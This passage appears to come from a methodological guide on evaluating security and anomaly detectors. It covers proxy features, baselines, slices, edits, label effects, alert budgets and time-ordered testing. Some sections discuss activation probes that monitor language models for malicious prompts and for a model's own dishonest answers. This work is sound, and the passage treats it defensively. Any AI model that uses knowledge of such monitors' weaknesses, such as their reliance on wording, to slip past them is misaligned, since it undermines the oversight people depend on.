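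AndroZoo, for example, is a widely used collection of more than 11 million Android apps from 18 sources. About 80% of the apps come from Google Play, but 70% of those flagged by at least ten virus scanners come from Chinese markets. A researcher who samples benign and malicious apps from the collection without regard to origin will therefore make the app market a proxy for malware.

To measure the effect, Arp and colleagues built two datasets, each with 10,000 benign apps from Google Play and 1,000 malicious apps. The malicious apps came from Chinese markets in one dataset and from Google Play in the other. They trained linear classifiers on both datasets, using the features of two published detectors, DREBIN and OPSEQS. With DREBIN's features, recall was 0.964 when the malware came from Chinese markets and 0.846 when it came from Google Play. Accuracy fell only from 0.994 to 0.980, because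 ten in eleven apps were benign. With OPSEQS's features, recall fell from 0.883 to 0.734. The address play.google.com was among the five features that most strongly indicated a benign app.

The proxy may not be the only cause of the fall in recall. Malware on Google Play has got past the store's own checks, so it may be harder to recognise anyway. But the classifiers in the single-market test had trained on Google Play malware, and a classifier that had only seen malware from Chinese markets could do even worse.

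VulDeePecker is a recurrent neural network that reads short pieces of program code and flags those with a security flaw. Arp and colleagues compared it with a linear model that uses only runs of three neighbouring symbols, ignores the order of the runs, and has about one eighteenth as many parameters. They used 39,757 pieces of code, 26% of them labelled "vulnerable". At a false positive rate of 2.9%, the network caught 81.8% of the vulnerable pieces and the linear model caught 96.3%, although their AUCs were nearly equal, at 0.984 and 0.986. Arp and colleagues infer that the network probably combines telltale symbols and makes little use of their sequence.

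It is less clear which symbols these are. In the data, certain buffer sizes occurred almost only in safe code. For example, 115 of the 116 buffers of size 32 were in pieces labelled as safe. But the network cannot have used these sizes, because its preprocessing replaces numbers with generic placeholders. The preprocessing also cuts each piece to 50 symbols, which sometimes removes the information needed to decide whether the code is safe. Any skill the network shows on those pieces must come from something other than the flaw.

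The last case is Kitsune, a network intrusion detector that computes 115 features for each packet and feeds them to an ensemble of autoencoders. Arp and colleagues tested it on a 119-minute recording of a small network in which the Mirai malware starts to spread after 74 minutes. For comparison, they counted the packets in a sliding 10-second window and flagged any count outside the usual range for clean traffic. This single-feature rule had an AUC of 0.998, against 0.968 for Kitsune. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, it caught 99.6% of malicious packets and Kitsune caught 88.2%.

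All normal activity in the recording seems to stop when the attack begins, so Arp and colleagues suspect that somebody merged separate recordings. They caution that the packet rule might not catch a real infection, which would probably make up a tiny share of the traffic, and that Kitsune may well detect other attacks. The comparison also doesn't prove that Kitsune relies on the packet rate. But a high score on this recording is not evidence that a detector can do more than count packets.

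### Anomaly detectors that are right for the wrong reasons

A model of normal events is trained without incident labels, so it cannot learn a proxy for the label as a classifier does, but it can still flag incidents because of irrelevant features. Ruff and colleagues warn that noise and irrelevant features can dominate the distances such models compute and so mask real anomalies.

*The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (Kauffmann, Ruff and colleagues, 2020) examined how often detectors rely on a proxy. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unintended gestures by the people around him. The study tested three kinds of detector: a density estimate that scores an image by its distance from normal images, an autoencoder, and a deep network that maps normal images close to a fixed point. It used two datasets. MVTec contains photographs of 15 kinds of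 products and materials, with every defect marked pixel by pixel, and the other dataset contains handwritten digits with artificial corruptions.

All three designs score an image by its squared distance from some template. For an autoencoder, the template is the reconstruction, and the score is

Σ (x_i − m_i)²,

where x_i is the value of pixel i in the image and m_i its value in the template. Each term is therefore that pixel's contribution to the score. For the deep network, which measures distance between computed features, the researchers worked backwards through the layers and divided each contribution among the inputs that had produced it. The result in each case is a heatmap of the pixels responsible for the score.

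They then compared each heatmap with the marked defect by cosine similarity, which is 1 if the two are identical apart from scale and 0 if they do not overlap. Their Clever Hans score is the AUC minus this similarity. The table shows some of the highest scores, with similarities calculated by subtracting each score from its AUC.

| Design | Product | AUC | Similarity | Clever Hans score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
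| Density estimate | Wood | 0.95 | 0.32 | 0.63 |
| Autoencoder | Bottle | 0.95 | 0.26 | 0.69 |
| Deep network | Toothbrush | 0.96 | 0.20 | 0.76 |
| Deep network | Zipper | 0.92 | 0.18 | 0.75 |

The heatmaps show which image features contributed to some of these scores. In an image of wood with small holes, the density estimate responded mostly to the grain. The autoencoder scored a contaminated bottle as anomalous because of fine details near its edge, not the large contamination in the middle. For an open zipper, the deep network responded mainly to the border between the fabric and the white background.

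Kauffmann, Ruff and colleagues attribute these errors more to the structure of the models than to the data. When images have many pixels, the distances between them become similar, and the density estimate behaves roughly like a distance from the average image. The detector then treats grain that differs from the average as anomalous, even though every plank has grain. An autoencoder may reconstruct a large, plain stain more easily than the fine detail of a normal bottle. A deep network discards some variation in its input, possibly including the defect. If this account is right, more photographs of normal planks would not fix the errors.

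The Clever Hans score is a rough measure. If a heatmap evenly covered a tenth of the defect and nothing else, the cosine similarity would be 0.32, the same as for wood in the table, even though the detector responded only to the defect. The individual heatmaps are better evidence because most of their weight lies outside the defect.

The researchers also tried averaging the standardised scores of the three designs. The average had a lower AUC on MVTec than the deep network, but its heatmaps overlapped more often with the defects. Because of this overlap, the researchers expected the average to generalise better, but they did not test this.

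In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) tested whether reliance on irrelevant features causes failures later. They used a detector that scores each photograph by its distance from the most similar normal ones, and tested it on five MVTec products where it worked well. The heatmaps mostly pointed to the defects, but part of the score came from the background, chiefly from high frequencies, meaning variation between neighbouring pixels.

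The researchers then changed the program that shrinks the photographs before detection. The new program smooths each image as it shrinks it, which improves the picture but removes high frequencies. The detector missed 26% of defects, up from 4%, and its F1 fell from 0.92 to 0.80. The F1 of PatchCore, a more sophisticated detector, fell from 0.92 to 0.85. When the researchers blurred the input so that neither detector could use high frequencies, the F1 scores with the new program were 0.93 and 0.96.

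The smoother images had lowered the anomaly score of every photograph, so the detector may have missed some defects because the threshold stayed the same. Resetting the threshold on new photographs of normal products might have caught some of them. A factory that monitored only false alarms would have had no reason to reset it, because lower scores also mean fewer false alarms.

### Comparing the detector with simple baselines

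The easiest test for a proxy is to measure how well much simpler methods perform. A builder can score the test set with each feature on its own, then with a linear model and any obvious rule, all at the detector's false positive rate. In the disk example, the log format alone matches the detector's recall. The builder should then ask why log format would be related to disk failure.

Another useful baseline is a classifier given only information that should not be enough for the task. Language researchers have long used such baselines when testing whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another. A classifier given only the second sentence can still do much better than chance. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026) audits a widely used collection of fake news with classifiers given only metadata, and argues that when such a baseline succeeds, the benchmark deserves scrutiny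 before the model does. For an incident detector, the baseline might use only file sizes, timestamps and machine names. These can also identify the dataset an event came from, a problem that *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) examines in classifiers of malicious prompts.

*False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) compared probes, small classifiers trained on a language model's internal activations, with a simple baseline. The probes separated malicious from benign prompts with more than 98% accuracy when the training and test prompts came from the same collections. The baseline, a naive Bayes classifier that only counts words and short phrases, reached between 84% and 100%, and mostly above 95%. Activations from models with up to 72 billion parameters therefore added little on this test.

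A good baseline result shows that the detector could rely on the same features, but doesn't prove that it does. The features may also be real symptoms of an attack rather than proxies, as a flood of packets is for some attacks. Single-feature baselines also miss proxies that combine several features. Suppose that the machines used to stage attacks had a time zone that did not match their language setting. Neither setting alone would separate attacks from normal traffic, and a linear model of the two might also fail, but a neural network could learn the mismatch.

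Baselines also help check claims that one architecture is better than another. Le (2026), in *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments*, found careful studies of intrusion detection that contradict each other. One reports 99.9% accuracy for random forests and 98% for convolutional and recurrent networks, while others rank different neural networks first. Le thinks differences in how the studies tested the models explain the disagreement better than differences between the models do.

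### Testing slices of the data

Two slices of the test data can show whether a detector relies on a suspected proxy: incidents without the proxy and normal events with it. In the disk example, the detector catches none of the failures without the outdated format and flags every normal event that has it. A detector that did not use the format would have the same recall and false positive rate in these slices as elsewhere, because the example assumes slow reads are equally common with either format.

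Wang and colleagues tested probes on normal events that contain a suspected proxy, in this case harmless prompts with threatening words, such as a question about how to kill a Python process. The probes flagged between 40% and 80% of these prompts. In a medical example from Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues, a classifier that detects COVID-19 from chest X-rays wrongly flagged 14% of negative images overall but 40% of those from one of its two sources.

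The slice of incidents without the proxy may be very small, and it is empty if the proxy accompanied every past incident. Recall in the slice may also be low because incidents without the proxy are harder to detect. Running a baseline that uses only known symptoms on the same slice helps to check this. In the disk example, a baseline that uses only slow reads would catch 35 of the 50 failures that the detector misses, so those 35 are detectable. The main limitation is that a builder can only make a slice for a feature that somebody has thought of and recorded.

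### Editing or removing the suspected feature

Changing only the feature in an event tests more directly whether the detector uses that feature. For example, converting the log of a disk failure with slow reads from the outdated format to the new one lowers its score from 7.19 to −0.35 and removes the alert, although the disk is still failing. Converting the log of a normal event without slow reads to the outdated format raises its score from −4.14 to 3.40 and causes a false alarm.

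Finding a proxy in the data does not show that a model relies on it. *When a Data Artifact Isn't a Shortcut* (2026) studied artificial datasets for training language models by reinforcement learning. The study used a classifier to identify a real statistical artefact in the data, but found no measurable difference in how much models relied on it. It recommends following up such a finding with an intervention, where computing resources allow, before redesigning the data.

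Wang and colleagues edited malicious prompts to make them harmless while keeping their form, for example by changing "How to make a bomb" to "How to make a bread". Probes that had caught nearly all the originals still flagged between 63% and 92% of the harmless versions. The researchers then had a language model paraphrase some of these harmless prompts, and the probes flagged at most 17% of the paraphrases, and in one case none. Since both versions were harmless, the difference must come from the wording. The paraphrases may also have resembled the benign training prompts more closely, which would be another sign that the probes relied on style.

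Editing a feature can produce events unlike any in the training data, so the detector may fail because the event is unfamiliar, even if it never relied on that feature. Removing the feature from the training data and retraining avoids this problem, but shows only whether a detector can do the task without the feature, not whether the original detector relied on it.

Arp and colleagues tested two systems that identify a program's author from its style. The data came from a programming contest, in which many participants paste their own template into every entry and leave much of it unused. When the researchers deleted unused code from the test programs only, accuracy fell by 48%. When they also deleted it from the training programs and retrained the systems, accuracy was only 6% to 7% below its original level. The systems had relied heavily on the unused template code, but they could learn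 other signs of authorship without it.

Recovery after retraining is reassuring only if the remaining features are real symptoms. They may be other proxies, as in Atif and Ali's detector, which still failed on a second network after its time-to-live features were removed. Removing a proxy that would have kept working also makes the detector less accurate. Without the log format, the disk detector catches 70 of 100 failures in 10,000 events instead of 95, and raises 495 false alarms instead of 99. Whether to accept that loss depends on how likely failures are to spread beyond the old hall.

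A related test checks whether the detector has become better at recognising the proxy itself. *Truth over Tricks* (2025) trained misinformation detectors on data in which an article's sentiment revealed its label. Afterwards, the detectors were better at telling positive from negative texts in two unrelated datasets, despite having no training on sentiment labels. This shows that the detector has picked up the proxy, but finding out how many alerts depend on it still requires editing the input.

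### Using explanation methods

Explanation methods estimate how much each part of an event contributed to its score, so nobody has to name a suspected proxy in advance. For a linear model, the builder can read the largest weights, which can reveal a proxy such as an app store's address. For neural networks, the usual output is a heatmap or a list of influential words, which is often less clear. In the VulDeePecker case, the most influential symbols included brackets and commas, which occur in both safe and vulnerable code, and Arp and colleagues found the explanations hard to interpret.

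A heatmap shows where in an image the detector responds, but not which feature it responds to. In the inspection example, the pixel heatmaps looked mostly reassuring, and the researchers identified the problem only after separating the contributions by frequency. People also tend to look at a few striking images. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) notes that heatmap analyses rarely support conclusions about a whole dataset or include a statistical test, and it proposes a method that does both.

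Other methods estimate how much a model relies on concepts that people can name, such as a ruler beside a mole. These methods can miss a concept the model relies on or flag one it does not use. *ICON decomposition* (2026) inserted a microscope artefact into images of melanoma, a skin cancer, and trained classifiers with different amounts of this contamination. Three existing methods showed only slight and inconsistent differences between a classifier that relied on the artefact and one that had never seen it. Existing methods also flagged artefacts that a classifier could not have learned, because no training image contained them.

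Auditing a model with images in which the artefact and the disease usually occur together can produce such false findings, because a response caused by the disease may be attributed to the artefact. Where possible, auditors should use data in which the two vary independently, and they should confirm any finding with an edit.

### Proxies that nobody suspected

Slices and edits can only test features that someone already suspects, so a builder should also look for features that nobody has thought to question. Two ways to find them are to rank every recorded feature by how well it separates the classes alone, and to read through missed incidents and false alarms to see what they have in common. The people who collected the data can often say how they collected incidents differently from normal events. In the Android case, counting the apps from each market would have been enough to raise suspicion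 about the market as a proxy.

A team can also test its own audit. One member inserts an artificial proxy into a copy of the training data, such as a faint mark on most images of defects, and retrains the detector. The others then try to find the proxy without knowing what it is. If they fail, then finding no proxies in the real detector is little evidence that it has none. If they succeed, that is weaker evidence that the audit works, since an artificial mark may be easier to recognise than a proxy that looks like a plausible symptom.

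Some proxies will pass every check on past data. Response leakage may look like a symptom unless the data include the time of the first response. If every past failure had come from the old hall, all of them would have the outdated format, so no slice could test the detector on failures without it. Editing the format could still show that the detector relied on it, but only if somebody had thought to try that.

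## Choosing between normal data, labelled incidents and both

A builder who distrusts the recorded incidents can leave them out and train a model on normal events alone. Such a detector can't learn a proxy for the incident label, but it also learns nothing about what past incidents looked like. The builder can also train on normal events and then adjust the model with any available labelled incidents.

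### The case for each

Labels help because most unusual events are harmless. A server running its yearly backup may look much stranger than one whose memory is slowly filling up, but only the second needs an engineer. A detector trained on past memory leaks has a basis for ranking the second higher, which a model of normal events lacks. Some of the benefit of training on labelled incidents also extends to new incidents. In Zaro's experiment, all four classifiers caught a larger share of unseen attack families than either model of normal events did.

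A model of normal events does not depend on which incidents have been recorded. *Rethinking the Unsupervised Paradigm in Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2025) notes that archives of equipment failures contain too many severe, obvious failures and too few slow degradations. In its example, a detector trained on labelled failures missed a sensor's downward drift because no downward failure had occurred in the training period. This is a single example, but the problem is general. The paper recommends a model of normal behaviour for newly installed equipment and a detector trained on labels once failures have accumulated.

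In the simulated industrial data of *Evaluating Anomaly Detectors for Simulated Highly Imbalanced Industrial Classification Problems* (2026), models of normal events performed best until the training data held at least 20 to 50 anomalies. They got no worse after that, but the other designs improved and overtook them. With few features, it was best to switch straight to a classifier, while with more features the combined designs did better. The variety of anomalies also matters, because fifty failures of one type of bearing would meet the threshold but give a detector little help in recognising a cracked pump housing.

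### Relative scoring bias

Ye, Chen and Zheng (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Bias in Deep Anomaly Detection*, measure what labels change by comparing two detectors at the same false positive rate. Let s be the score of a detector trained only on normal events, and s′ the score of one that also trained on labelled incidents. Their thresholds τ and τ′ flag the same share of normal events. The relative scoring bias is the difference in recall:

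ξ(s, s′) = P(s′(x) > τ′ | incident) − P(s(x) > τ | incident).

It is positive when the labels raise recall. The two detectors need the same false positive rate because either could raise its recall by lowering its threshold.

A builder can also calculate how labels change recall for each kind of incident. If labels change recall on kind k by ξ_k, and that kind makes up a share w_k of incidents, overall recall changes by w_1 ξ_1 + … + w_K ξ_K. Labels that raise overall recall one year can therefore lower it the next because the mix of incidents has changed, even if the detector has not.

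For a worked example, suppose that scores follow Gaussian (bell-shaped) distributions, and write N(m, 1) for a Gaussian with mean m and standard deviation 1. Normal events score N(0, 1) with both detectors. A false positive rate of 5% then puts the threshold at 1.645, and incidents that score N(m, 1) have a recall of

Φ(m − 1.645),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below z. Before the detector sees any labels, known and novel incidents both score N(2, 1). Training on labels moves the known kind up to N(4, 1) and the novel kind down to N(1, 1).

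| | Known kind | Novel kind |
|---|---|---|
| Recall without labels | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Recall with labels | 0.99 | 0.26 |
| Relative scoring bias | +0.35 | −0.38 |

A test that contains only the known kind of incident measures the gain from labels but misses the loss on the novel kind. AUC understates that loss, since on the novel kind it falls only from 0.92 to 0.76 while recall falls by more than half. The detector with labels catches more incidents overall if novel ones make up less than about 48% of the total. A team might reject it anyway if a missed novel incident does far more harm than a missed known one.

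### Experiments on clothing, soil and radio signals

Ye and colleagues ran this comparison with six detectors. Two of them, an autoencoder and Deep SVDD, trained on normal events only. Deep SVDD is a network that maps normal events close to a fixed point. The other four were versions of these two that also trained on labelled anomalies, so they are combined designs rather than ordinary classifiers. Deep SAD and the hypersphere classifier push labelled anomalies away from the fixed point, and two modified autoencoders learn to reconstruct them badly.

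The three datasets contained small images of clothing, satellite measurements of soil, and recordings of the radio spectrum used by mobile phones. In each dataset, one class served as normal, another supplied the labelled anomalies, and the rest supplied novel kinds of anomaly. There was one labelled anomaly for every ten normal training events, and every threshold gave a false positive rate of 5%.

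The radio data held two kinds of narrowband attack and two kinds of wideband attack. Deep SVDD caught 99% of both wideband kinds but almost none of the narrowband ones. Deep SAD, trained with added labelled examples of one narrowband kind, caught 99% of that kind and 93% of the other, but only 38% and 50% of the two wideband kinds. The other three combined designs also gained recall on narrowband attacks and lost much of their recall on wideband ones.

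For the clothing data, the table shows recall when tops were the normal class. The first column comes from Deep SVDD and the others from Deep SAD, with different labelled anomalies.

| Kind of clothing | No labels | Shirts | Sneakers | 90% shirts, 10% sneakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shirt | 9% | 71% | 11% | 70% |
| Pullover | 13% | 90% | 13% | 90% |
| Coat | 14% | 92% | 13% | 91% |
| Dress | 17% | 24% | 16% | 23% |
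| Bag | 49% | 38% | 80% | 56% |
| Trousers | 32% | 7% | 31% | 6% |
| Boot | 92% | 29% | 100% | 87% |
| Sandal | 30% | 26% | 99% | 84% |
| Sneaker | 55% | 12% | 100% | 100% |

Training with labelled shirts greatly improved detection of pullovers and coats, which look like shirts, but recall fell on five of the eight kinds absent from training. Average recall over those eight kinds rose only from 38% to 40%, so a builder who looked only at that average would conclude that the labels had made no difference.

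Labels did little harm when the labelled anomalies looked very different from normal events. Training on sneakers, which look nothing like tops, raised recall on sandals, bags and boots and left recall on the other kinds roughly unchanged. The exception was the hypersphere classifier's recall on trousers, which fell from 32% to 11%, though results varied widely between runs. In the soil data, with very damp grey soil as the normal class, labelled red soil raised Deep SAD's recall on every other kind. Labelled damp grey soil, which is much closer to the normal class, lowered recall on cotton crops from 96% to 80% and on soil with vegetation stubble from 40% to 19%.

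Ye and colleagues suggest that labelled anomalies close to the normal class force a larger change in the scoring function, which affects the detection of new kinds of anomaly unevenly. If so, the riskiest labels are often the ones a builder needs most, because a model of normal events already catches many incidents that look very different from normal. In the radio data, labelled wideband attacks did no harm, but they raised recall on narrowband attacks only from 3% to 6% and from 2% to 3%.

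More varied labels restored much of the lost recall. When sneakers made up only 10% of the labelled anomalies, recall on boots was 87% instead of 29%, and on sandals 84% instead of 26%. Recall on trousers, which resemble neither shirts nor sneakers, stayed at 6%. Few incident archives have one labelled incident for every ten normal events, so the effects may be smaller in practice.

Newer methods show the same trade-off. In one comparison in *IMPACT* (2026), WSAD-DT, which trains on labelled anomalies, had an AUC of 0.97 on the kinds of anomaly it had seen and 0.61 on unseen kinds. MOSAD had 0.54 and 0.75. The paper's own method had nearly 1.00 and 0.76, so training on labels need not always weaken detection of unseen kinds. However, its lead over MOSAD on unseen kinds was within the variation between runs, and a paper's tests of its own method deserve some caution.

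### Narrow labels and broad outliers

An ordinary classifier can fail in a similar way. In *Reimagining Anomalies*, Liznerski, Varshneya and colleagues (2024) used handwritten digits in seven colours. Red digits and the digit one in any colour counted as normal, and all other digits were anomalies. A classifier trained on normal digits and blue anomalies had an AUC of 0.75 on anomalies of all colours, while the same type of classifier trained without any real anomalies had an AUC of 0.98.

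The better classifier had still trained on outliers, which were coloured handwritten letters. This technique, called outlier exposure, uses a large collection of unrelated examples in place of anomalies. Deep SVDD, trained only on normal digits, had an AUC of 0.79 in the same setting. The classifier trained with narrow labels was therefore much worse than the one trained with broad outliers, but only slightly worse than Deep SVDD. That small gap is no larger than the variation between Deep SVDD's runs.

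To see what the classifiers had learned, the researchers trained a generator to edit anomalies until the classifier scored them as normal. For the classifier trained on blue anomalies, an edited blue zero looked roughly like a normal digit, but an edited cyan five or yellow eight did not. This suggests that the classifier had learned to treat blue as anomalous and had learned little about other colours.

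Liznerski and colleagues conclude that builders should use specialised methods, such as outlier exposure or combined designs, because these are less prone to the problem. Their result supports the recommendation for outlier exposure, but it is doubtful for combined designs. They describe the hypersphere classifier as one of the most competitive combined designs, yet it lost about half its recall on wideband attacks in the radio experiment.

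Outlier exposure also requires a suitable collection of outliers. It worked surprisingly well on German traffic signs with everyday photographs as outliers, averaging an AUC of 0.94, against 0.58 for Deep SVDD. But Liznerski and colleagues acknowledge that it can fail when the outliers do not represent real anomalies well. For example, a detector trained with another company's server logs as outliers might learn to recognise that company's log format.

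### Shortcuts learned from normal events

Training on normal data alone does not remove this danger. Normal training events often share features unrelated to being normal, such as a scanner, lighting or background. A model may take a shortcut by treating one of these as a sign of normality. In *Explainable Deep One-Class Classification* (2020), a one-class model responded to a watermark in the corner of some horse photographs rather than to the horses.

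*A Contrastive Teacher-Student Framework for Novelty Detection under Style Shifts* (Mirzaei, Nafez and colleagues, 2025) tested how much such shortcuts matter, using 12 pairs of image datasets. The datasets in each pair shared a definition of an anomaly but differed in style, for instance because the images came from different hospitals. Ten existing detectors had average AUCs between 0.73 and 0.83 on images in the training style, and between 0.58 and 0.64 on images in the other style.

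Performance fell most on brain scans. The healthy training scans showed the skull, but scans in the second dataset did not, possibly because preprocessing had removed it. A detector called RD4AD, which compares the features computed by two networks, had an AUC of 0.99 for tumours in the first dataset and 0.44 in the second. Mirzaei and colleagues explain that a model may learn the skull as a normal feature and so label every scan without one as anomalous.

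That explanation accounts for false alarms but not fully for the AUC. If the missing skull raised every score by the same amount, a detector with a fixed threshold would flag far more healthy brains, but tumours would still score higher and the AUC would stay at 0.99. An AUC of 0.44 means that tumours no longer tended to score higher than healthy brains. Resetting the threshold would therefore stop the false alarms without restoring detection.

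Operators would notice a flood of false alarms, but the disk detector in the earlier example never produced one. Shortcuts can also make a detector miss incidents. Mirzaei and colleagues point out that a model that relies on style may classify an anomaly in the familiar style as normal.

Their remedy is to train the detector against artificial anomalies that have the same style as the normal images. An existing network first identifies the part of an image that matters most to its content. The researchers then distort that part and leave the rest unchanged. Because the originals and the distorted copies share a style, the detector has to learn something about the content to tell them apart. The researchers also vary colours and other superficial features in both groups.

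On brain scans, the detector had an AUC of 0.98 in the familiar style and 0.79 in the new one. Without artificial anomalies and the parts of the training method that depend on them, it had 0.92 and 0.54. Distorting random parts of the image gave 0.93 and 0.75, so most of the improvement in the new style did not depend on finding the important part. Across the seven pairs made from existing medical and driving datasets, the full method's AUC still fell from 0.88 to 0.75 on average. The results on industrial images are weaker evidence because the researchers created the new style by lightly editing backgrounds, and training also included light edits.

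### Training with one to ten incidents

Some builders have thousands of normal events and only a handful of incidents. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, studied this situation with probes trained on a language model's activations to detect either spam emails or the model's own dishonest answers. They used between 1 and 150 positive examples (spam or dishonest answers) and compared training with an equal number of negative examples to training with all the negatives available, which were 1,750 emails or 340 honest answers.

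With 1 to 10 positives, using all the negatives raised the average AUC of the five best probe types by 0.045 for spam and 0.055 for dishonesty. Recall at a false positive rate of 1% rose by 9.3 and 3.4 percentage points, respectively. With 50 to 150 positives, the gain in AUC nearly disappeared, but recall still rose by 1.5 and 4.1 points.

A simple calculation shows why extra negatives help most when positives are scarce. Suppose a probe finds the direction that separates the two classes by subtracting the average activation of the negatives from that of the positives. If activations vary equally in both classes, the sampling variance of this difference is proportional to

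1/n₁ + 1/n₀,

where n₁ is the number of positives and n₀ the number of negatives. With five of each, the sum is 0.4. Using 1,750 negatives lowers it to 0.2, which is the same as with ten of each. More negatives can't reduce it any further, because the remaining uncertainty comes from the five positives. With 100 of each, the sum is already only 0.02, so there is little left to gain.

The gain from extra negatives did not clearly carry over to different data. Tyagi and Heimersheim tested the spam probes on text messages instead of emails. For probes trained on 1 to 10 positives, using all the negatives raised AUC by 0.012 but lowered recall by 3.1 points. With 50 to 150 positives, both measures fell. More normal events from the same source help a probe learn that source, but not what spam looks like elsewhere.

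The tests were also easier than many real monitoring tasks. The researchers kept only examples that the language model seemed able to answer correctly, and they acknowledge that spam is a fairly simple concept for such models. They also identified the five best probe types by their AUC in the same experiment, so the results look somewhat better than a builder should expect from a type chosen in advance.

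### Adding synthetic incidents to the training data

Tyagi and Heimersheim also used GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI language model, to write new spam emails based on the 1 to 10 real ones. Doubling the number of positives this way raised AUC by 0.026 and recall by 10.4 points on average for the five best types of probe. This was roughly as good as having twice as many real examples. Expanding the positives tenfold or twentyfold gave worse results, particularly when there were very few real emails.

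The researchers suspect that the probes began to learn the style of the generated emails. They read some of these emails and found several that were very similar. Probes that compared each email with the average of each class became much worse with heavy expansion, while those that used a sparse set of features kept improving even at twentyfold. On text messages, expanding the positives three to five times tended to help, but larger factors did not consistently help.

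If a language model wrote most of the incidents and people wrote all of the normal emails, the model's style is a proxy for the label. A builder could weaken this proxy by having the same model rewrite some of the normal emails, so that both classes contain its style. The same reasoning applies to the distorted images, which shared the style of the normal ones. But generated variations of five known incidents teach a detector little about kinds of incident that none of the five represents, and recall on generated incidents is a poor substitute for recall on real ones.

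### Training both and dividing the alerts

Since neither design is always better, a builder should usually train both and compare them:

1. **Measure the starting point.** Train a model of normal events and measure its recall on each kind of recorded incident. A low recall marks a kind for which labels could help a lot, but which may be close enough to normal events for its labels to harm recall on other kinds.
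2. **Train with labels.** Train a second detector on normal events and labelled incidents. If there are only a few incidents, use all the available normal events and try doubling the incidents synthetically, but not much more.
3. **Withhold each kind in turn.** Retrain the second detector without that kind, set both thresholds to the same false positive rate, and record the relative scoring bias on the withheld kind. Keep the results separate, because an average can hide large gains and losses.
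4. **Change the source of the normal events.** Measure both false positive rates again on normal events from another site, machine or period. A sharp rise suggests that a detector has learned a shortcut.
5. **Divide the alert budget.** Decide how many false alarms the operators can handle, and how much of that allowance each detector gets.

Small differences in the third step mean little when there are few incidents of a given kind. Ye and colleagues prove that the number of test events needed to estimate the relative scoring bias grows with the inverse square of the acceptable error, so halving the error takes about four times as many events.

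If either detector can raise an alert in the last step, the total false positive rate is at most the sum of the two separate rates, and recall is at least that of the better detector. The table applies this to the Gaussian example, with a total false positive budget of 5% of normal events.

| Budget for the model of normal events | Budget for the detector with labels | Recall on the known kind | Recall on the novel kind |
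|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0% | 64% | 64% |
| 4% | 1% | at least 95% | at least 60% |
| 2.5% | 2.5% | at least 98% | at least 52% |
| 0% | 5% | 99% | 26% |

The detector trained on labelled incidents needs only a fifth of the budget to catch nearly all the known incidents, which leaves four fifths for the model of normal events. By these minimum figures, the even split catches more incidents in total if novel ones make up less than about 24% of all incidents, and the four-to-one split catches more above that share.

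The builder could instead add the two scores and use one threshold. In this example, that would catch 68% of novel incidents if the scores varied independently within each class, but only 44% if they varied together perfectly. Two detectors trained on the same normal events are likely to fall somewhere in between, so the builder has to test the combined score on kinds of incident withheld from training. Separate thresholds also show operators which detector raised each alert, so a team can shift the budget if one detector produces mostly false alarms.

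The comparison may show that one detector should get almost the whole alert budget. In Zaro's data, the random forest caught so many more unseen attacks than either model of normal events that an even split would have wasted many alerts. A team might still reserve a small share for the model of normal events, because the withheld kinds of incident all come from the same records, which include only kinds that somebody noticed.

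## Testing in time order

A random split may put an outage from March in the test set and a nearly identical one from June in the training set, although a detector running in March could not have learned from the June outage. A time-ordered test avoids this by training only on data from before a chosen date and testing only on data from after it. The score is usually lower than on a random split, but it is usually a better estimate of how the detector will perform in use.

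### How a random split gives away the future

An outage may write hundreds of almost identical log lines, and a random split scatters them across the training and test sets. If an outage writes just five lines and 70% of all lines go into training, there is a 99% chance that a line in the test set has at least one of the other four in the training set. The detector can then recognise the outage without having learned any general symptom. *Interpretable Cyber-Physical Attack Detection in Smart Grids* (2026) describes the same problem in electricity networks, where detectors score short windows of measurements and each window strongly resembles its neighbours.

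Random splits also raise the scores of detectors that learn mainly from normal logs. *Log-based Anomaly Detection with Deep Learning* (2022) tested three such detectors. They did much better when trained on randomly chosen logs than on the earliest ones, because the random sample included kinds of log message that only appeared later. *Log-based Anomaly Detection of Enterprise Software* (2023) kept the size of the training set the same and still found that most models did worse with a time-ordered split than with a random one.

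An evaluation can also train a detector on labels that would not have been available yet. If virus scanners first recognised a program as malicious in June, a detector trained in March could not have used that label, even if the program dates from January. *Reviewer Integration and Performance Measurement for Malware Detection* (2015) measured the effect at a false positive rate of 0.5%. Cross-validation, which repeats a random split so that every part of the data serves once as the test set, overstated detection by 20 percentage points compared with a test that used only labels available at the time. Putting the programs in time order but keeping the later labels reduced the overstatement only to 19 points.

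Finally, a builder may compute features over the whole period. A feature such as "number of failures on this server this year" includes the failure the detector is supposed to predict. A less obvious case is a feature that records how rare a log message is. If the builder counts messages over the whole year, a message that first appeared during an October outage and became common afterwards will not look rare, even in October.

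### Running the test

A time-ordered test needs reliable timestamps for both events and labels. With those, the procedure is as follows:

1. Choose a cut-off date. Train on events from before it and test on events from after it. Leave out any incident that straddles the date, since its near-copies would otherwise land on both sides.
2. Give each training event the label it had on the cut-off date. Test events should have the best labels available now, because they have to establish what really happened.
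3. Fit everything else on the earlier data as well, including the scaling of features, the choice of model and the alert threshold. Set the threshold on the last few weeks before the cut-off, and keep those weeks out of training.
4. Keep the real proportion of incidents in the test data.
5. Score each week or month of the test period separately.
6. Repeat the test with several cut-off dates.

Researchers often break the third rule without noticing. *How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection* (2026) discusses detectors that analyse records of how programs and files on a computer affect each other. Some evaluations of these detectors set the threshold from the distribution of all the test scores, or assume that the test data contain malicious outliers, but an operator cannot do either on the day an event arrives.

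The fourth rule matters because precision depends on how common incidents are, and so does F1:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The detector in the first section has a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 2%. When 1% of events are incidents, its F1 is 0.42. If a researcher balances the test set so that half the events are incidents, the same detector has an F1 of 0.88.

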